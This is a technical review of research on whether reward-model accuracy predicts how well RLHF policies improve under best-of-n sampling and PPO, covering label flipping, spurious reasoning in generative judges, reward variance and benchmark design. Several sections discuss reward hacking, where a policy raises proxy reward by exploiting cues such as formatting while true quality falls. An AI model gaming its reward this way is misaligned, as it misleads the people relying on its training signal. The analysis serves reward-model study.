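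An unequal NDR rules out the simple model with one normal distribution for all answers, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anything goes wrong among extreme answers. The NDR is an average over prompts that gives more weight to prompts on which the gold model's scores vary widely. Suppose that half the prompts are chat and half are math, and that within each kind the scores of models A and B are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.9 on chat and 0.5 on math. Model A's scores have a standard deviation of 2 on chat and 1 on math, while model B's have 1 on chat and 2 on math. With A as gold, the NDR is (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5)/3 = 0.77. With B as gold, it is (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5)/3 = 0.63.

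Reward models do seem to differ by subject in this way. With best-of-n sampling, the NDR on math prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on math prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, difficult chat, code and safety prompts. If the noise had been the same size on every prompt, all of these accuracies would have predicted the NDR about equally well. With PPO, even accuracy on math had a correlation of only 0.145 with the NDR on math. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one type of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

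However, noise that varies between prompts can't explain the falling gold rewards. If all the rewards are normally distributed within each prompt, the average gain is a fixed multiple of the expected maximum of n normal draws, so it can't rise and then fall. The decline with the 15% model as gold is therefore stronger evidence of a failure beyond normal noise than the outliers or the asymmetry.

### Where misranked answers mattered

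Wen and colleagues also asked whether some ranking errors matter more than others. They sampled many answers to each prompt, sorted them by gold reward and divided them into bins. They then built test sets by taking the better answer from one bin and the worse answer from another, and checked how well accuracy on each test set predicted the NDR.

The most informative tests compared middle-ranked answers with low-ranked ones for best-of-n sampling, and high-ranked answers with middle-ranked ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization. PPO moves the policy toward answers that the gold model ranks highly, so errors among good answers do the most damage.

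This explanation suits PPO better than best-of-n sampling. With normally distributed noise, a proxy with 75% accuracy would pick an answer from 1,280 that is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average gold reward, ahead of 99% of the initial policy's answers, so errors near the top should matter for best-of-n sampling too. The reason may also be statistical, since a test set predicts well only if the proxies' accuracies on it vary enough, and how much they vary depends on how hard the pairs are. The result is still useful to people who build tests, because it means a test suited to best-of-n sampling may not be the best one for PPO.

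### How far the design resembles ordinary reward models

The derivation adds random noise to scores, but the experiment flips labels, and these are quite different. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. After a share α of all labels has been flipped at random, A appears as the preferred answer with probability

p′ = α + (1 − 2α)p.

With 15% of the labels flipped, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.78 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.57. Any probability above one half stays above one half as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. With unlimited data, then, flipping labels would make a reward model less confident without changing how it ranks any pair. The ranking errors arise because the data are finite and the model generalizes from mislabeled examples. These errors probably depend on the content of the answers.

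Experiments support this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped. The predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, which they describe as added uncertainty, not a reversal of predictions. So an experiment with flipped labels can show that accuracy is insufficient for these reward models, but it is not a controlled test of the effect of adding normally distributed noise to a score.

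Uniform flips also differ from human mistakes, which are more likely when two answers are close in quality. Aouad and colleagues imitated this in their noisy runs by making the chance of a wrong label depend on the gap in gold reward between the two answers.

Another limitation is that all ten reward models were built on the same base model, Llama-3-instruct-8B, so the gold model and the proxy probably share some errors. *Helping or Herding* (2023) used one reward model to select answers and others to score them. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model overestimated the true reward of the top-ranked answer. The gold model may therefore score answers chosen by the proxy too highly, and a human judge might have found larger losses. Gao and colleagues had already warned that correlation between reward models could limit what their own setup shows about real ones. Aouad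 and colleagues reduced the problem by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen3 family.

Wen and colleagues also ran checks with Qwen2.5 models and with public reward models. They tested the public reward models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. These models matter most here because they were not made by flipping labels. But the test used best-of-32 sampling, or 2.5 nats, so it covers only mild optimization. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, later used 14 public reward models on math problems with best-of-1,024 sampling, or about 5.9 nats.

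The position of the expected curve is also uncertain, because Wen and colleagues do not say how they normalized the reward scores. They plot ρ², but if they scaled each model's scores to unit variance, the curve should show ρ. A point that looks like an outlier above one curve could lie exactly on the other. This does not affect the main argument, because either curve allows only one value of d_π for each accuracy.

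### Would validation loss do better?

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. To test this, they trained proxies with many combinations of model size and training data, then compared each proxy's validation loss with the gold reward of the responses it selected in best-of-1,000 sampling.

The loss on a pair depends on the margin between its two scores. If the proxy scores the preferred answer r_w and the other answer r_l, the loss is

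log(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)).

Two proxies can both be 75% accurate and have very different average losses. Suppose each ranks three out of four pairs correctly. If the first gives margins of 3 on the correct pairs and is wrong by 0.1 on the other, its average loss is 0.22. If the second gives margins of 0.1 on the correct pairs and is wrong by 3 on the other, its average loss is 1.25.

The loss depends on the size of errors, so it can reveal a problem that accuracy misses. In the earlier example of rare bonuses, if the bonuses were around 50 points, the roughly 1% of pairs ranked wrongly would add about 0.5 to the average loss.

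However, multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the loss but not which answers best-of-n sampling selects. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies to remove such differences in scale when comparing reward scores. Flipped labels create these differences because they lower a model's confidence more than its accuracy. Two of Wen and colleagues' reward models could therefore have had similar accuracy but quite different losses, so their results don't contradict the hypothesis.

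The evidence for it is thin, though. Most points in Gao and colleagues' comparison were averages over several training runs with different random seeds. Averaging hides differences between individual reward models with the same loss, and a developer choosing between two such models would need to know about those differences.

Wen and colleagues did try a measure based on confidence, the expected calibration error, which compares a reward model's confidence with its accuracy. It did not correlate significantly with the NDR. This does not test the hypothesis either, because a reward model can be badly calibrated just because its scores are on the wrong scale, and the scale does not affect which answer best-of-n sampling selects.

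## Other reasons why equally accurate reward models differ

A policy can end up with a low NDR because of Goodhart's law, when optimization exploits the proxy and the proxy reward rises a lot but the gold reward doesn't rise with it. The NDR can also be low without Goodhart's law, if the policy barely improves even on the proxy and the gold reward therefore has little chance to rise.

The NDR can't distinguish a flawed proxy from insufficient training because it is calculated only from gold rewards. Suppose that optimizing the gold reward directly raises it by 2 standard deviations, and that two policies trained against different proxies each raise it by 0.4. Both have an NDR of 0.2. If the first policy's proxy reward rose by 3 standard deviations and the second's by only 0.5, the first proxy has a serious flaw, while the second might still produce a good policy with longer training. Plotting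 proxy and gold reward together, as Gao and colleagues did, shows the difference.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, describe a clear case of exploitation. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that compare two answers, write out their reasons and give a verdict. The reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer from another language model, and the policy received +1 if its answer won and −1 otherwise.

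Wen and coauthors ran PPO twice from the same initial policy, Qwen3-8B, using Qwen3-14B as the reward model in one run and RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model, in the other. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

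Accuracy did not predict this. Lai and colleagues measured accuracy on three sets of comparisons: HelpSteer3, PPE-Preference and the benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RewardBench 2*. The two reward models differed by less than one percentage point on each. They differed much more in what Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts for which the reward model gave a wrong reason.

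| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In their example, a user froze up during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A reward model that scores the first answer higher because of its bullet points ranks the two answers correctly, but for the wrong reason.

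The rates depend on another language model's judgment. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and then checked whether the reward model had identified the same decisive factors. It also counted vague reasons, such as one answer being "more detailed", as spurious, so not every spurious verdict relied on a misleading feature. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini's checks, but they reviewed only 53 cases. The reward model's written reason may also differ from what produced its verdict.

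Lai and colleagues then compared the accuracy of several reward models with the average test scores of the resulting policies. The Pearson correlation was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When they instead used the share of pairs for which the reward model gave both the right verdict and a right reason, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96.

Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues list the scores of the policies trained with six other reward models. Among those six, the correlation for accuracy is 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE-Preference. The correlations for the measure that includes reasons are still higher, at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92, but six reward models are too few to establish how much better that measure is.

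Lai and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training two reward models from Qwen3-8B on the same data. They rewarded the first for right verdicts and the second only for right verdicts with right reasons. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 was again nearly equal, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but the spurious rate was 44.6% for the first and 34.6% for the second. The policies' average test score rose from 53.9 to 57.6 and 59.7, respectively. This supports the idea that the reasons matter, although the second reward model also received more information during training, from the reference explanations.

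The collapse under RRM-32B may be an example of causal Goodhart, though Lai and colleagues do not make this interpretation. Clear formatting often accompanies sound content, but a policy can learn to add the formatting without improving the content. Lai and colleagues think the policy exploited misleading cues, but they infer this from the spurious rates and the collapse, and did not track particular features through training. Simple padding is an unlikely cause, because they counted any answer more than 40% to 60% longer than the reference as a loss.

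Extremal Goodhart could have produced the same curves if the policy moved to unusual answers that RRM-32B misjudged. Based on Garrabrant's test, one could distinguish extremal from causal Goodhart by using RRM-32B only to select among answers from the unchanged Qwen3-8B. If the failure is purely causal, selection should still improve the answers.

### Slow learning with an accurate reward model

Policy gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely when its reward is above the policy's current average and less likely when it is below. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the policy's usual answers, these adjustments are tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that this can happen even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

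The quantity that matters in their analysis is the reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the gold reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

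V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variances still differ because a reward model can use most of its range on answers that a given policy rarely produces. For instance, it might score fluent answers far above gibberish but give all fluent answers almost the same score, so a policy that already writes fluently would learn little from it.

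To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They optimized Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons between answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also built an artificial proxy by shrinking the gaps between gold rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the artificial one and the gold reward.

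| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed proxy raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, optimizing one of the trained proxies raised the gold reward faster than optimizing the gold reward did. An NDR measured at that point would have been above 1.

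After one pass, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. Razin and colleagues point out that the second correlation is negative because they included a perfectly accurate proxy that they had designed to work badly, so the negative sign is not a general finding. The average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

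The main advantage of high variance is speed. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the trained proxies and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore matters more, and variance less, the longer one trains.

An experiment by Razin and colleagues with four public reward models shows both problems. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score on the original RewardBench, 65.4 against 90.9 for the best, but the highest reward variance for every policy they tried. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, the gold reward did not rise to match. The most accurate reward model was not always the best choice either, and the best choice depended on the policy. No single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy if reward variance depends on which answers the policy gives.

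Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem of slow learning because it uses only the ranking of answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of PPO in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Reward variance may have affected their PPO results in another way. Flipped labels lower a reward model's accuracy and also shrink the gaps between its scores. Unless the training procedure rescaled the rewards, policies would therefore have learned more slowly from the reward models with more flipped labels. Variance would then have caused part of the differences in PPO results that were attributed to accuracy.

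### Accuracy on the wrong answers

The proxies in the table also show how much accuracy can depend on the test set. Of the five trained proxies, the one trained only on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own answers (58.7%). If the noise is normal, an accuracy of 76.2% implies that best-of-n sampling would achieve 73% of the possible gain, while 58.7% implies 27%.

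Razin and colleagues found that proxies with this profile gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward at the expense of the gold reward. The underlying problem is that the distribution of the policy's answers shifts during training, which makes any fixed test set unreliable. Even a test on the initial policy's answers covers only the start.

Wen and colleagues found much less effect when they replaced the RewardBench answers with answers from the initial policy. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' result, because Razin and colleagues deliberately varied which answers their proxies had learned from. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in the flipped labels, so a model that did well on one kind of answer probably did well on the other.

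### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Even when measured on the right answers, accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors do no harm under policy gradient methods and that others help.

Their explanation starts from how fast an answer gains ground. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has an adjustable score that determines its probability, and this score grows at the rate

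(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore grow much faster than a rare answer that is excellent. In one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy initially gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% of the time, and spreads the remaining 79% over many bad answers, the average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast.

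The best answer becomes less likely at first, because the mediocre one takes probability away from it. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly all the time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer is now rarer and only 0.2 better than average, so the policy barely changes for a long time. If a proxy mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy moves directly toward the best answer and learns faster, even though the proxy is less accurate.

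Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If the best answer has initial probability p, reaching a nearly optimal reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the trap and at most on the order of 1/p without it. As p shrinks, the difference between these times grows without limit, but their ratio grows slowly and is only about 3, ignoring constants, when p is one in a million. The actual delay may be longer, since the proof gives only a lower bound.

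Two kinds of error usually do little harm. The first is an error in how far an answer's proxy reward falls below the policy's initial average, since the policy will generally move away from such an answer anyway. The second is an error on an answer that the policy almost never gives. But the longer training lasts, the rarer the answer must be for the error to stay harmless, and the required rarity grows exponentially with training time. Rare large errors like the bonuses in the earlier example could therefore still matter in a long run.

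One familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest proxy reward. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious one, which is giving a common bad answer a mediocre proxy reward. The policy can get stuck on that answer just as it can on a truly mediocre one. The proxy reward then stalls along with the gold reward, so a plot of the two would look like slow learning, even though an error caused the stall.

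Partial credit can create the same trap. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting rules, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each rule could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both rules could lead it to learn both. This did not always happen, and in some other cases partial credit worked better.

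These ideas suggest a different way to count errors. Shang and colleagues defined a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a misranked pair if the worse answer's proxy reward is below the average for the policy's own answers. They then trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 public reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and some of the accuracy measures' correlations were negative.

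It follows from the definition that even a poor reward model will get a high harm-aware accuracy if the test answers are much worse than the policy's own, because nearly all of them will fall below the average. Shang and colleagues also suggest a more basic limitation, that rankings contain only coarse information about the gold reward.

The theory uses a simplified model of training, with a single prompt, a fixed list of answers, exact gradients, very small steps, and a linear policy instead of a neural network. The proof about the mediocre answer also assumes that what the policy learns about one answer doesn't generalize to similar answers. Without that assumption, learning a mediocre answer may help the policy find a better one that resembles it, or lengthen the delay if the two have opposing features.

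### What benchmark accuracy can still predict

The evidence from RewardBench 2 is more favorable to accuracy. Malik and colleagues built the benchmark from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25% instead of 50%. Lai and colleagues split these sets of four into pairs, which explains why the scores they report are so high. On average, reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

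Malik and colleagues found that scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling. They describe the scores as a helpful signal for PPO, but the highest-scoring reward model did not necessarily give the best policy. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling, but for PPO it is better suited to making a shortlist.

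Shang and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they trained with policy gradients. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted their results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts did. However, part of RewardBench 2 measures more than ranking. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, a reward model scores better if the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

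Kim and colleagues asked which test designs best predict overoptimization, since measuring it directly takes more than 500,000 generated answers per reward model. Their "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the proxy and gold curves in best-of-n sampling, divided by the area under the gold curve. A higher value is worse. Wen and colleagues use the same name for the retained share, for which a higher value is better.

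The math section of the original RewardBench pairs human-written solutions with wrong ones from GPT-4. Scores from this design accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overoptimization among 14 reward models (an R² of 0.03). The human solutions were much shorter than typical model-written ones, so a reward model could tell the two kinds apart without checking the math. Comparing three right and three wrong solutions from a variety of language models raised the R² to 0.94. That test still used accuracy, in a strict form that requires every right solution to score higher than every wrong one.

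Kim and colleagues nevertheless advise against designing a benchmark solely to predict overoptimization, and recommend using the degree of overoptimization as a tool for checking benchmarks instead. One design had an R² of about 0.9 with overoptimization but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached 0.83 with PPO results. With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance. The advice is still sound, because a measure based on best-of-n sampling can't detect slow learning under PPO.

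Wen and colleagues used the same base model for their reward models and policy, so a mismatch between base models can't explain their main results. For developers who choose among public reward models, such a mismatch can be an additional source of variation.
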